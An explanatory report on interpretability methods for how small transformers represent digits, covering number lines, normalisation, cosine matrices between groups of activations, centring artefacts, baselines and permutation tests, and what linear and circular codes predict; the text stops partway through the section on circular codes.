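# How small transformers encode numbers as directions: angles, clusters and departures from a number line

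## Activations, directions and the idea of a number line

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and does arithmetic on them. A model that adds 3 and 4 correctly must represent both digits somewhere in its vectors, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, try to find out how. The simplest possibility is a number line, where the vector moves the same distance in the same direction each time the value rises by one. Alternatively, each value may have its own direction, or the ten digits may lie around a circle or in separate clusters. Much of the evidence comes from small transformers that researchers train only on arithmetic, because a network with a few layers and a single task is far easier to analyze than a chatbot.

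### Inside a transformer

A tokeniser first splits text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, single digits or groups of digits. The network has a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly specify that the token "8" denotes a larger quantity than the token "7", so a transformer would have to learn any number line it contains. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with the tokens 153 and 154, noting that it is unclear how often a model would have to encounter 153 before it could distinguish its value from that of 154.

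The embedding is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Blocks of two kinds then add to it. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes one layer as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(Norm(h_{ℓ−1})),

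where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, F_ℓ stands for the attention and MLP blocks together, and Norm rescales the vector before the blocks receive it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position while the network processes an input.

Researchers examine activations with a few standard tools. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) defines a linear probe as a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a constant, fitted to estimate a known quantity such as a count. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of activations spreads most, so that researchers can plot the activations along a few of them. These axes are a poor guide to what the network uses. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*,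 Guda (2026) found across eighteen models that the direction tied to the predicted token lies almost at right angles to the main axes of spread.

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's output by replacing it with an activation from another run and checking whether the output changes to match that run's. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copy vectors from a run where the model writes out its reasoning into a run where it must answer at once, and record which vectors make the answer correct.

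### Length, coordinate and angle

In this field, "magnitude" can mean the size of a number (as in 9 being larger than 2), the length of a whole vector, or how far a vector extends along one chosen axis. To see the difference, suppose a toy network with two-entry activations stores each digit n from 0 to 9 as the vector (n, 5).

| Value n | Activation | Coordinate on the first axis | Length of the vector | Angle from the second axis |
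|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 5) | 0 | 5.00 | 0° |
| 1 | (1, 5) | 1 | 5.10 | 11.3° |
| 5 | (5, 5) | 5 | 7.07 | 45.0° |
| 8 | (8, 5) | 8 | 9.43 | 58.0° |
| 9 | (9, 5) | 9 | 10.30 | 60.9° |

The coordinate rises in even steps, so these ten vectors form a perfect number line. Their lengths grow unevenly, and the angle increases by more than 11 degrees from 0 to 1 but by only 3 from 8 to 9. The vectors all point in different directions, so someone who looked only at the angles could miss the number line.

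If the line were moved so that the network stored each digit n as (n, 0), the digits' coordinates along the line would stay the same, but each vector's length would equal its digit, and the vectors for 1 to 9 would all point the same way. If the network instead stored the ten digits as points spaced evenly on a circle around the origin, every vector would have the same length and only the angle would distinguish the digits.

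Unlike the length, the coordinate has a sign, so −3 and 3 are different points on an axis even though they are equally far from zero. Papers also differ in how they use the word "direction". *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) applies it to any low-dimensional subspace, including a plane. In this report, a direction is a single way of pointing.

### The linear representation hypothesis

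The expectation of a number line comes from a broader conjecture, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models store the properties of a text along fixed directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state it formally. A feature z is any function that assigns a number to a text: whether the text is about dogs, for instance, or which digit it contains. Each feature has a fixed vector a, and the activation is the sum

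f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

The prediction for numbers follows in two lines. Let one feature be the value n of a digit and hold everything else about the text constant. The other terms then add up to some fixed vector c, and

f(n) = n·a + c.

Going from 3 to 4 adds the vector a, and so does going from 8 to 9, so the digits are evenly spaced along one line. The formula leaves c free, so the line need not pass through the origin, and the toy code above, with a = (1, 0) and c = (0, 5), satisfies the hypothesis. The even spacing depends on taking n itself as the feature. A model that stored the logarithm of n would still place the numbers on one line, but the steps would shrink as n grew. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports this kind of compression in pretrained language models.

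A scalar code stores a value only as a coordinate along one fixed direction, with or without a constant offset. A number line is a scalar code in which consecutive values are equally spaced. A structured code needs more than one direction to store the values.

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties* argues that we should expect a scalar encoding because a model that generalises well should have activations that mirror the structure of its data, and many numeric properties, such as birth years, naturally form a line. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) provides supporting evidence. It compared linear probes for number values with two-layer neural-network probes, which could have detected a curved encoding, and found no clear advantage for the neural-network probes.

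A linear probe that recovers numbers accurately does not show that they are encoded along a single axis. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, which concerns how features enter the activation, from linear accessibility, which concerns whether a linear probe can recover them. For example, a model could give each digit its own perpendicular direction, so that 0 is (1, 0, …, 0), 1 is (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on up to 9. These points do not lie on a line, because every digit is equally far from every other, but a probe with weights 0, 1, 2, …, 9 recovers each value exactly.

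A probe's weights don't reliably point along the direction in which the activations differ. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the two directions for probes that separate successful from unsuccessful patches, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern of activation that the probe picks up was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. That pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the two group means, with a cosine of 0.99.

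Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that an activation is a sum of a few such representations. They accept the second and dispute the first, mainly because they found that language models represent the days of the week and the months as circles. Each circle lies in a plane, so they still call it linear in a looser sense. But a circle is not a number line, and the mapping from an integer token to its value, which they give as an example of a one-dimensional feature, might also have extra dimensions.

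### What normalisation does to length

The Norm step in the layer formula is one reason to study angles. RMSNorm, one of the two versions transformers commonly use, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so every output has length √d, where d is the number of entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13), a vector of length √2 ≈ 1.41. The vector (6, 8), which is twice as long, gives the same result, while (4, 3), which has the same length as (3, 4) but a different angle, gives (1.13, 0.85). *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes the operation as a projection onto a sphere of radius √d. RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, which is the same for every input.

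LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that this removes whatever part of the vector lies along (1, 1, …, 1). *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that the division afterwards scales what remains to length √d, where d is the number of entries. For (3, 4), the average is 3.5, the remainder is (−0.5, 0.5), and the output is (−1, 1). In two dimensions, LayerNorm sends every vector whose second entry is larger to (−1, 1) and every vector whose first entry is larger to (1, −1), so the output shows only which entry was larger. When a vector has hundreds of entries, removing one dimension loses little information.

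With the toy digits under the code (n, 0), RMSNorm maps every digit from 1 to 9 to (1.41, 0), so the next block cannot tell them apart. Under (n, 5), the digit 0 becomes (0, 1.41), 5 becomes (1, 1) and 9 becomes (1.24, 0.69). The constant second entry turns a digit's position on the line into an angle, which RMSNorm preserves. A normalised network can therefore use a number line as long as the line misses the origin or other features supply an offset.

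*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* concludes that a block's computation depends on the direction of its input far more than on its scale. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) explains that each block normalises only its own copy of the input, so the residual stream keeps its length, which grows with depth as blocks add their outputs. The longer the vector, the less a given addition turns it. Adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) turns the vector by 45 degrees, but adding it to (10, 0) turns it by less than 6. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) identifies this as a practical problem, because training tunes the size of a layer's output to the typical length of the stream, and a token with an unusual length is rotated too much or too little.

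### Turning a vector against stretching it

Several experiments from 2026 disturb direction and length separately. A fair comparison needs changes of equal size, since a large rotation will do more harm than a slight stretch whether the network relies more on direction or on length. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, therefore moved the vector the same distance δ in both conditions. For a vector of length 20 and δ = 5, this means either multiplying it by 1.25 or 0.75, or turning it by about 14 degrees towards a random perpendicular direction.

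They applied these changes in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer open model, and measured the loss (the average penalty for poor next-token predictions) on 281 sentences. The vectors in those layers have lengths of roughly 15 to 25. Without either change, the loss was 4.107. At δ = 1, rotation raised it by 0.368 and stretching by 0.009, a ratio of about 43. The ratio fell to 5.4 at δ = 5 and to 1.4 at δ = 20, where both changes wrecked the model's predictions.

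The results for grammar were the opposite. Vardhan and Teja gave the model 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs" and checked which it rated more probable. It chose the grammatical sentence in 89.5% of pairs when undisturbed, 87.9% after rotation at δ = 5, and 69.1% after stretching. Length therefore matters for subject-verb agreement in this model. They attribute this to length tracking how deeply a word sits in the sentence's grammatical structure, but the correlation they report is 0.142, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, so I expect most of the explanation lies elsewhere.

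The loss result also held in the larger Pythia-1.4B and in OPT-1.3B. It reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, where stretching was about five times as harmful as rotation at δ = 2. Vardhan and Teja suspect the cause is RMSNorm, which TinyLlama uses instead of LayerNorm. That is doubtful as a general explanation, because RMSNorm discards length as thoroughly as LayerNorm does. Another possible explanation is that a displacement of 2 is a much larger fraction of a vector's length in TinyLlama than in Pythia.

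Other RMSNorm models behave more like Pythia. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Mehrafarin and Konstas took the last vector of a prompt that required an immediate answer and rotated it towards a target, which they built for each question from the vectors used in successful patches. Over 25 reasoning tasks, rotating the vector a quarter of the way gave 54% accuracy in Llama and 56% in Qwen, and rotating it all the way gave 85% and 86%. They then inserted the target itself at various lengths. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 87% when the target was between half and four times its normal length, but fell to 70% and 60% at a quarter of the length. This drop would be expected if later blocks can easily change the direction of a short vector.

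Guda ran a rougher comparison in ten models, on the large part of the residual stream that remains after removing the few directions most closely tied to the next token. Scrambling the direction of that part while preserving its length left 6.1% of the generated texts identical to the originals, while halving its length left 38.8% identical. A single scramble shifted the next-token probabilities by 2.846 nats (a unit of divergence between distributions), compared with 0.047 for a single halving. Some of this sixtyfold gap reflects distance alone, because a random scramble moves a vector by about 1.4 times its length and halving moves it by 0.5 times its length.

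Probes can also detect concepts from an activation's direction alone. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on vectors rescaled to length 1 did about as well as probes on the raw vectors, while probes given only the length stayed near chance. The comparison is uneven, because a length is one number and a direction takes thousands to describe. Length still affected fluency. When Aparin and Gaintseva pushed activations hard towards a concept and then lengthened them by 20% at the same angle, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, improved by a factor of about 1.8, while measures of the concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

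These experiments make it likely that a trained transformer keeps most of its information about a number in the direction of its vectors, but none of them varied a digit's value to see where that value was encoded. Their results are compatible with a number line or with a more elaborate code. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) lists earlier findings of linear, circular and helix-like number codes, and differences in angle alone cannot distinguish among them. If the ten toy digits are shifted so that the origin lies on their line, midway between 4 and 5, the vectors for 0 to 4 point exactly opposite to those for 5 to 9, although the digits are still evenly spaced on a straight line. So when a model's vectors for different values point in different directions, training may have produced a richer code, or the differences could come from where the origin lies relative to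 an ordinary number line.

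## Measuring the angle between groups of activations

Researchers have to measure the angles between a model's vectors for different values before they can explain why the vectors point in different directions. Two arithmetic problems differ in more than one digit, so a single pair of activations is little help, and researchers collect many activations for each value and average the cosine over pairs. Several steps in this short calculation can produce patterns that look like properties of the network.

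### From activations to a cosine matrix

The procedure begins with choosing a layer and token position. In a small transformer that adds 47 and 38, the vector at the "7" might hold a digit of the input, and a few layers later the vector at the equals sign might hold a digit of the answer. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token before the answer, at layer 43 of 48 in Gemma 4 12B, an open model that accepts text and images. The paper compares sums and differences written as text with the same problems drawn as pictures, and only that position had the same meaning in both formats. Linear probes could also read the result at earlier positions, but swapping activations changed the answer most reliably at the last one.

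The researcher then runs the network on many problems, records the activation at the chosen place, and groups the activations by one value, such as a digit or a carry-in (the amount passed into a column from the column to its right). Everything else about the problems should vary in the same way in every group. This is difficult with sums of two digits. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, but only 9 + 9 gives 18, so anything peculiar to a pair of nines will look like a property of the number 18.

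Next comes the cosine itself. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, gives the standard definition, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. If the researcher first scales every activation to length 1, the cosine of a pair is simply its dot product. For a group a with unit vectors u₁, u₂, … and a group b with unit vectors v₁, v₂, …, containing n_a and n_b examples, the mean pairwise cosine is

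C_ab = (1 / (n_a n_b)) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ.

Computing the cosine for every pair of groups gives a matrix with one row and one column per value. Ten digits give a 10 × 10 matrix, which has 45 distinct entries off the diagonal because the cosine of 3 with 7 equals that of 7 with 3. The diagonal holds the average cosine within each group. Values arranged on a line, on a circle or in clusters produce different patterns in this matrix.

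### What averaging does to the angle

The average of all the dot products between two groups equals the dot product of the two groups' averages. If m_a and m_b are the mean unit vectors of the groups, then

C_ab = m_a · m_b = R_a R_b cos θ,

where R_a and R_b are the lengths of the two means and θ is the angle between them. R is 1 when all the activations in a group point the same way, and it shrinks towards 0 as they spread out. The cosine of the group means is cos θ alone. The mean pairwise cosine therefore combines the angle between two groups with the spread inside each of them.

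Suppose the digit determines a component of length 0.6 in each unit vector. The rest of the vector has length 0.8, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and points in a new perpendicular direction for every problem. Over many problems these remainders cancel, so each group's mean has length R = 0.6. Two groups whose means point in the same direction then have a mean pairwise cosine of 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.36. Converting that cosine to an angle gives about 69 degrees, although the means are 0 degrees apart. If the means pointed in opposite directions, the mean pairwise cosine would be −0.36, which converts to about 111 degrees instead of 180.

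The entries on the diagonal need one more step. A group of n vectors has n² ordered pairs, and their average cosine is R². But n of those pairs match a vector with itself and have a cosine of 1. Leaving them out gives

W = (n²R² − n) / (n(n − 1)) = (nR² − 1) / (n − 1).

With ten problems per group, the leftover components in the example do not cancel completely, so R² is 0.36 + 0.64/10 = 0.424. The formula gives (4.24 − 1)/9 = 0.36, the same as the figure between groups. Someone who kept the self-pairs would get 0.424. They could then conclude that activations for the same digit resemble each other more than activations for different digits, even though the two groups have the same direction.

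Dividing C_ab by the within-group term √(W_a W_b) cancels the effect of the spread and recovers the angle. In the example, this gives a cosine of 0.36/0.36 = 1, or an angle of 0 degrees. The correction is unstable when W is close to zero, because the value then has little influence on the direction of the activations.

Another common measure compares each vector with the group's mean. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used both measures on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Braun built each steering vector from 250 pairs of prompts by averaging the differences between the two activations in each pair, then calculated the cosine of each difference with every other difference and with the average. For unit vectors, the average cosine with the mean direction is exactly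 R, while the average over pairs is close to R². The same group could therefore score 0.6 on one measure and about 0.36 on the other, so "average cosine similarity" is comparable between papers only if they used the same measure.

Averaging the raw activations instead of the unit vectors gives longer activations more weight in the group mean. This changes the mean only slightly unless length varies a lot within a group or depends on the value.

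### The shared component and centring

Unrelated activations often point in similar directions and so have a positive cosine, a tendency called anisotropy. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) sampled random pairs of activations from every layer of many trained models. They found anisotropy in language models that read whole words, characters or bytes. Every layer of the speech models tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2, although a few vision models stayed close to zero. They also fed random inputs to an untrained transformer block, and the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. A small arithmetic transformer could therefore have positive cosines throughout its matrix for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

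The usual explanation is that all activations share a component. Godey and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting the average vector left language-model representations almost evenly spread over all directions. They also tested whether the average cosine correlated with the length of the mean activation across layers. It did in most models that split text into word pieces, but not in GPT-2 or in some of the speech models. The missing correlation is weak evidence against a shared component in those models. The average cosine over a large sample is R², so a high average always means that the unit vectors have a substantial mean. Godey and colleagues instead measured the mean of the raw activations, whose length also depends on how much the activations grow from layer to layer.

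A large shared component can make the raw cosine between two groups high even when their value-specific components point in opposite directions. Suppose the groups share a component of length 3, and each has a value-specific component of length 1 at right angles to it. If the two value-specific components are opposite, the raw cosine is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8.

Luisto calculated the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in thirteen pretrained models, including several versions of BERT, T5 and GPT-2. The averages ranged from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in DistilBERT, with GPT-2 at 0.27, and Luisto remarks that a cosine near −1 "seems to be unheard of". The component shared by the embeddings may be enough to explain this. If every GPT-2 embedding has 27% of its squared length in the shared component, two embeddings whose remaining parts are exactly opposite have a cosine of 0.27 − 0.73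 = −0.46. The same calculation gives +0.06 for DistilBERT. Real embeddings don't all have the same share, but these averages make it hard for two raw vectors to have a cosine near −1. Luisto's observation also covers whole vocabularies at the input, so it is weak evidence about the vectors for ten digits in the middle of a network trained on arithmetic.

Researchers remove the shared component by centring, which means subtracting the mean of all the group vectors from each of them. Take K groups and call the centred means c₁ to c_K. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

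0 = |c₁ + … + c_K|² = Σ |c_k|² + Σ_{j≠k} c_j · c_k.

If all the centred means have the same length L, the first sum is KL². The second has K(K − 1) terms, which average L² times the average cosine. Solving for that cosine gives

average off-diagonal cosine = −1 / (K − 1).

With two groups, the cosine between the centred means is −1. One centred mean is half the difference between the group means and the other is minus half that difference, so they point in opposite directions whatever the network has learned. This applies to a carry-in that is always 0 or 1, and to a plus and a minus sign. Opposite directions can count as evidence only if they appear before centring, or after the researcher subtracts a mean calculated from other data.

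Three centred means of equal length must lie 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5 for every pair. For ten digits, the average cosine must be −0.11, but individual pairs can vary widely. If every digit had one exact opposite, for example, those five pairs would account for the whole negative total, and the other 40 pairs would average zero. When the centred means differ in length, the constraint applies to the dot products and the average cosine can move away from −1/(K − 1), but two groups are still exactly opposite.

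Centring also removes a dimension, so the output vectors that Juan and colleagues used for the ten digits span at most nine dimensions once centred. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, applied the same kind of measurement to six moral concepts, such as care and fairness, and found that their directions filled five dimensions at every layer. Five is the maximum for six centred vectors, and six random vectors would also reach it after centring. The result shows that the concepts do not collapse onto one direction, but it is not evidence of any particular arrangement.

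Despite these side effects, centring can reveal a real match. Juan and colleagues rotated the number vectors from different types of problem into a common set of axes and compared the vectors for the same number. The average cosine was only 0.334. When they also allowed each type of problem its own offset, the average rose to 0.951 on numbers they had not used to estimate the offsets.

### What to compare a cosine with

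The simplest baseline is a set of random vectors. If we rotate the axes so that one unit vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a second unit vector is the second vector's first entry. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. In a small transformer with d = 256, this is about 0.06, so a single cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable. The average of all 45 cosines among ten random vectors varies much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

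The relevant d is the number of dimensions that the activations use. The full activation has 3,840 entries, but Juan and colleagues compared vectors inside subspaces of 22 and 13 dimensions, where random cosines have spreads of 0.21 and 0.28. Explained variation is usually measured by squared length, so a cosine of 0.1 means that one vector explains 0.1², or 1%, of another, although Luisto describes the share as 10%.

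Even unrelated directions in a trained network usually share a component, so random vectors are an easy baseline to beat. Reblitz-Richardson used a stricter control. The study trained a linear probe for each of six moral concepts on activations from OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. Each probe learned to separate 32 sentences that express the concept from 32 neutral sentences matched for length, grammar and topic. At a middle layer, the average cosine between the probes' weight vectors was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes trained the same way on non-moral concepts such as tense and sentiment. This makes it much more likely that the moral concepts share something, but moral sentences are also more emotional than most, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test emotional, non-moral sentences as a control.

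The same experiments show how a shared reference can make unrelated concepts look related. When all six non-moral concepts used one common set of 40 neutral sentences instead of separate matched sets, their average cosine rose from 0.013 to 0.53. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a, b and r are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, with r as the common reference. The differences a − r and b − r have a dot product of 1 and lengths of √2, so their cosine is 1/2 even though a and b are unrelated. Similarly, measuring the digits 1 to 9 as differences from the digit 0 would give cosines of about 0.5 even if the directions for all ten digits were perpendicular to one another.

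Noise in the group vectors has the opposite effect and makes related groups look further apart. Split-half agreement estimates the size of this effect. The researcher divides one group at random into two halves, averages each, and takes the cosine of the two averages. The activations in both halves are for the same value, so any cosine below 1 comes from sampling.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a baseline in a study of how language-model agents use stored facts. It compares a direction extracted from prompts that present a fact as a retrieved memory with one from prompts that present it as ordinary context. The cosine between them was 0.736, while directions from two random halves of the memory prompts had a cosine of 0.942, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference. The paper treats 0.942 as an upper bound, but directions from two full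 samples would agree more closely because each would be based on twice as much data. If doubling the sample halves the noise variance, a split-half cosine s corresponds to 2s/(1 + s) at full size, which is 0.970 here. Dividing 0.736 by 0.970 gives 0.76, or an angle of about 41 degrees instead of 43, provided that both directions are equally noisy.

In a related check, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 training pairs with replacement 200 times and retrained each probe on each sample. A direction counted as stable if its retrained versions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. Most directions in the first six layers did not pass, with averages of 0.74 to 0.80, but nearly all in the later ten layers did. A probe that classifies every test sentence correctly can still fail this check, because many different directions separate 64 training sentences in a 2,048-dimensional space.

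### Testing for clusters

A cosine matrix for ten digits often seems to contain blocks, and a permutation test can check whether a particular grouping is unusual. The researcher calculates the average cosine within the proposed clusters and subtracts the average between them, then repeats this for every other way of dividing the digits into clusters of the same sizes. The p-value is the share of all divisions, including the proposed one, whose difference is at least as large as the proposed division's.

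The number of possible divisions limits how small the p-value can be. Moral psychologists divide the six concepts that Reblitz-Richardson studied into two groups of three. There are only ten ways to do that, so p cannot fall below 0.10 even if the model's vectors match the theory perfectly. The observed values were between 0.40 and 0.80, depending on the layer. They don't support the predicted groups, but they are also weak evidence against them, because the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

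Ten digits can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p is about 0.008. That is low enough for a single test, such as odd against even digits, but not for the same test at ten layers, where a strict correction for multiple testing would require p below 0.005. Adding more arithmetic problems doesn't lower this minimum, because the test permutes the digits and there are still only ten.

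The test is invalid if the researcher chose the clusters by looking at the matrix. One of the 126 divisions has to score highest, even among ten random vectors, so testing the highest-scoring division will always give p = 0.008. Choosing the clusters on half of the arithmetic problems and testing them on the other half does not solve this, because both halves come from the same network and will show the same accidental arrangement of digits. A better test is to choose the clusters on one network and apply them to others trained from different random starting weights.

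Researchers can also shuffle the value labels among individual activations. With thousands of activations, this can produce a tiny p-value, but it tests only whether the activations depend on the value at all. A significant result for a division chosen in advance also does not prove that the clusters are separate. If similarity falls with numerical distance, as it could along a number line, dividing the digits into 0–4 and 5–9 will score well even though there is no gap between 4 and 5.

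Juan and colleagues tested whether numbers that lie far apart in one type of problem also lie far apart in another. They compared the real match with 1,000 random relabellings of the numbers. None matched as well, so they reported p = 1/1001, the smallest value that 1,000 relabellings can give. More relabellings could have lowered it.

### Averages against single examples

Group means and single activations give different cosines even when the underlying directions are the same. In the earlier example, the value determines a component of length 0.6 and the rest varies from problem to problem. The average of n such vectors has a squared length of 0.36 + 0.64/n, of which the part that two groups share contributes 0.36 whatever n is. The table gives the resulting cosines for two groups with the same true direction.

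| Examples per average | Cosine between two averages | Cosine between one average and one single example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The cosine between averages over 100 problems in one condition and single activations in another would be 0.59, compared with 0.98 between two sets of averages. The difference would come entirely from the number of examples averaged.

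Juan and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same representation of a number for different tasks. They used addition and subtraction problems, each in text and in images, with results from 0 to 99. For each of the four combinations, they searched for a 22-dimensional subspace in which swapping coordinates between two problems also swapped the model's answers. When they used a subspace learned from text for the same operation in images, it recovered 53.2% of the achievable effect on average. After they rotated and rescaled the coordinates to fit, it recovered 91.4%. The model therefore arranges numbers in similar patterns for the different tasks, but along different directions. Comparing vectors across tasks without the rotation would understate the similarity.

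They then isolated a 13-dimensional part of each subspace that has no direct effect on the model's next digit. In this part they averaged the activations for each result and measured the steps from one number's average to another's. They fitted a rotation and scale on 80 of the 100 numbers and used them to predict the steps between the other 20 in a different type of problem. The predicted and actual steps had an average cosine of 0.807. Random 13-dimensional subspaces, also with no direct effect on the digit, reached 0.558, and shuffling the numbers before the fit brought the cosine to about zero. Almost any such subspace therefore gives most of the 0.807, and the chosen one adds about 0.25.

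Juan and colleagues added a task without arithmetic, in which the model only had to repeat a number such as 43. Many sums produce 43, so the arithmetic vector for 43 was an average over many prompts, but only one prompt asked the model to repeat it. To make the comparison fair, they drew one correctly answered arithmetic problem for each number from 10 to 89, and repeated the draw 200 times.

With this estimator-matched control, the average cosine between steps was 0.655 for pairs of arithmetic tasks and 0.690 for repetition paired with arithmetic. The arithmetic figure had been 0.807 with averages, so averaging probably accounts for much of that agreement, although the two analyses also cover different ranges of numbers. A second measure, which correlates the distances between numbers without fitting a rotation, was higher for pairs of arithmetic tasks (0.633) than for repetition paired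 with arithmetic (0.518). Both orderings held in all 200 draws.

The result held across repeated draws of arithmetic problems, so it does not depend on which problems were drawn. But this does not show that repeating a number produces a cleaner version of the same code. Matching the number of examples does not change how much the examples vary, and an activation from "17 + 26" may contain traces of 17 and 26 that are absent when the model only repeats 43. The formula R_a R_b cos θ predicts a higher cosine for the less variable task even if the angle is the same, which could explain a gap as small as the one between 0.655 and 0.690.

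Averaging does not always change the outcome much. Juan and colleagues fitted the rotation between text and images and recovered 71% of the achievable effect using averages for each result, and 72% using individual problems. The method for finding a direction can matter more. For the six moral concepts, Reblitz-Richardson obtained an average cosine of 0.22 from probe weights and 0.41 from differences between group means, using the same model and sentences.

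## What each kind of number code predicts for the angles

Each way of storing the digits 0 to 9 implies a particular cosine matrix, but some very different codes imply the same one. The predictions below assume an ideal network in which every activation for a given digit is the same vector, so sampling noise and the rest of the arithmetic problem have no effect. It also helps to know a code's rank, the number of dimensions its vectors span.

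### A line with an offset

A scalar code stores the digit n as

x_n = b + f(n)u,

where u is a vector of length 1 and b is an offset that is the same for every digit. Any part of b that points along u only shifts all the coordinates by the same amount, so we can count it as part of f and take b to be at right angles to u. If b has length β, the angle between b and x_n is

φ_n = arctan(f(n)/β).

However large f(n) becomes, this angle stays between −90 and 90 degrees, because every vector has the same positive component β along b. All ten vectors therefore lie in one half of the plane that contains b and u. The cosine between two digits is

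cos(φ_n − φ_m) = (β² + f(n)f(m)) / (√(β² + f(n)²) √(β² + f(m)²)).

If f rises with n, so does φ_n, and the angles add up along the line. For example, the angle from 0 to 9 is the angle from 0 to 5 plus the angle from 5 to 9. The total is always less than 180 degrees, so no three digits can all be more than 90 degrees apart. If they were, the angle between the lowest and highest would be more than 180 degrees.

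If β = 10 and f(n) = n, the digit n becomes (n, 10). The angle is 26.6 degrees between 0 and 5, 15.4 between 5 and 9, and 42.0 between 0 and 9. The entries of the raw matrix fall smoothly from 1 on the diagonal to 0.74, the cosine between 0 and 9, in the far corners. Entries equally far from the diagonal differ slightly, because the angle between neighbouring digits shrinks from 5.7 degrees for 0 and 1 to 3.3 for 8 and 9.

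Centring the vectors subtracts their mean, (4.5, 10), which turns the digit n into (n − 4.5, 0) and puts the origin midway between 4 and 5. The cosine is then exactly 1 between digits on the same side of the origin (0–4 or 5–9) and exactly −1 between digits on opposite sides. Two opposite clusters in a centred cosine matrix are therefore not evidence against a number line.

The average cosine does not show this. With 20 pairs at a cosine of 1 and 25 at −1, the average is −0.11, the same as for any ten centred vectors of equal length.

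In real data, a number line should produce blocks that fade towards the boundary between them, because the digits near the middle have the shortest centred vectors and noise turns those the most. Suppose each centred vector has a sampling error of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction. The cosine between 0 and 9 then weakens only from −1 to −0.95, but the cosine between 4 and 5 weakens from −1 to −0.20. The blocks also fade if the researcher scales the vectors to length 1 before subtracting the mean, because the digits then lie on an arc instead of a line. In that case the cosine is −0.98 between 0 and 9 but only −0.64 between 4 and 9.

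A logarithmic scale places larger digits closer together. With f(n) = log(n + 1), where adding 1 avoids the logarithm of zero, and the same offset of 10, the angle between 0 and 1 is 4.0 degrees and the angle between 8 and 9 is 0.6 degrees. The mean coordinate is 1.51, between those of 3 (1.39) and 4 (1.61). After centring, the blocks are therefore 0–3 and 4–9 instead of 0–4 and 5–9, but the cosines are still exactly 1 and −1. With f(n) = n², which spreads larger digits further apart, the blocks would be 0–5 and 6–9. Any rising f splits the digits into two unbroken runs at the point where f crosses its mean.

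A scalar code can produce even a raw cosine near −1 if its line passes close to the origin and extends to both sides of it. With the vectors (n − 4.5, 0.1), for example, the cosine before any centring is −0.999 between 0 and 9, and already −0.92 between 4 and 5.

### Circles

A circular code with period T stores the digit n as

x_n = b + r(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

where r is the radius and the two coordinates lie along perpendicular directions. The dot product of two points on the circle is r² cos(2πn/T) cos(2πm/T) + r² sin(2πn/T) sin(2πm/T). By a standard trigonometric identity, dividing by r² leaves

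cosine = cos(2π(n − m)/T).

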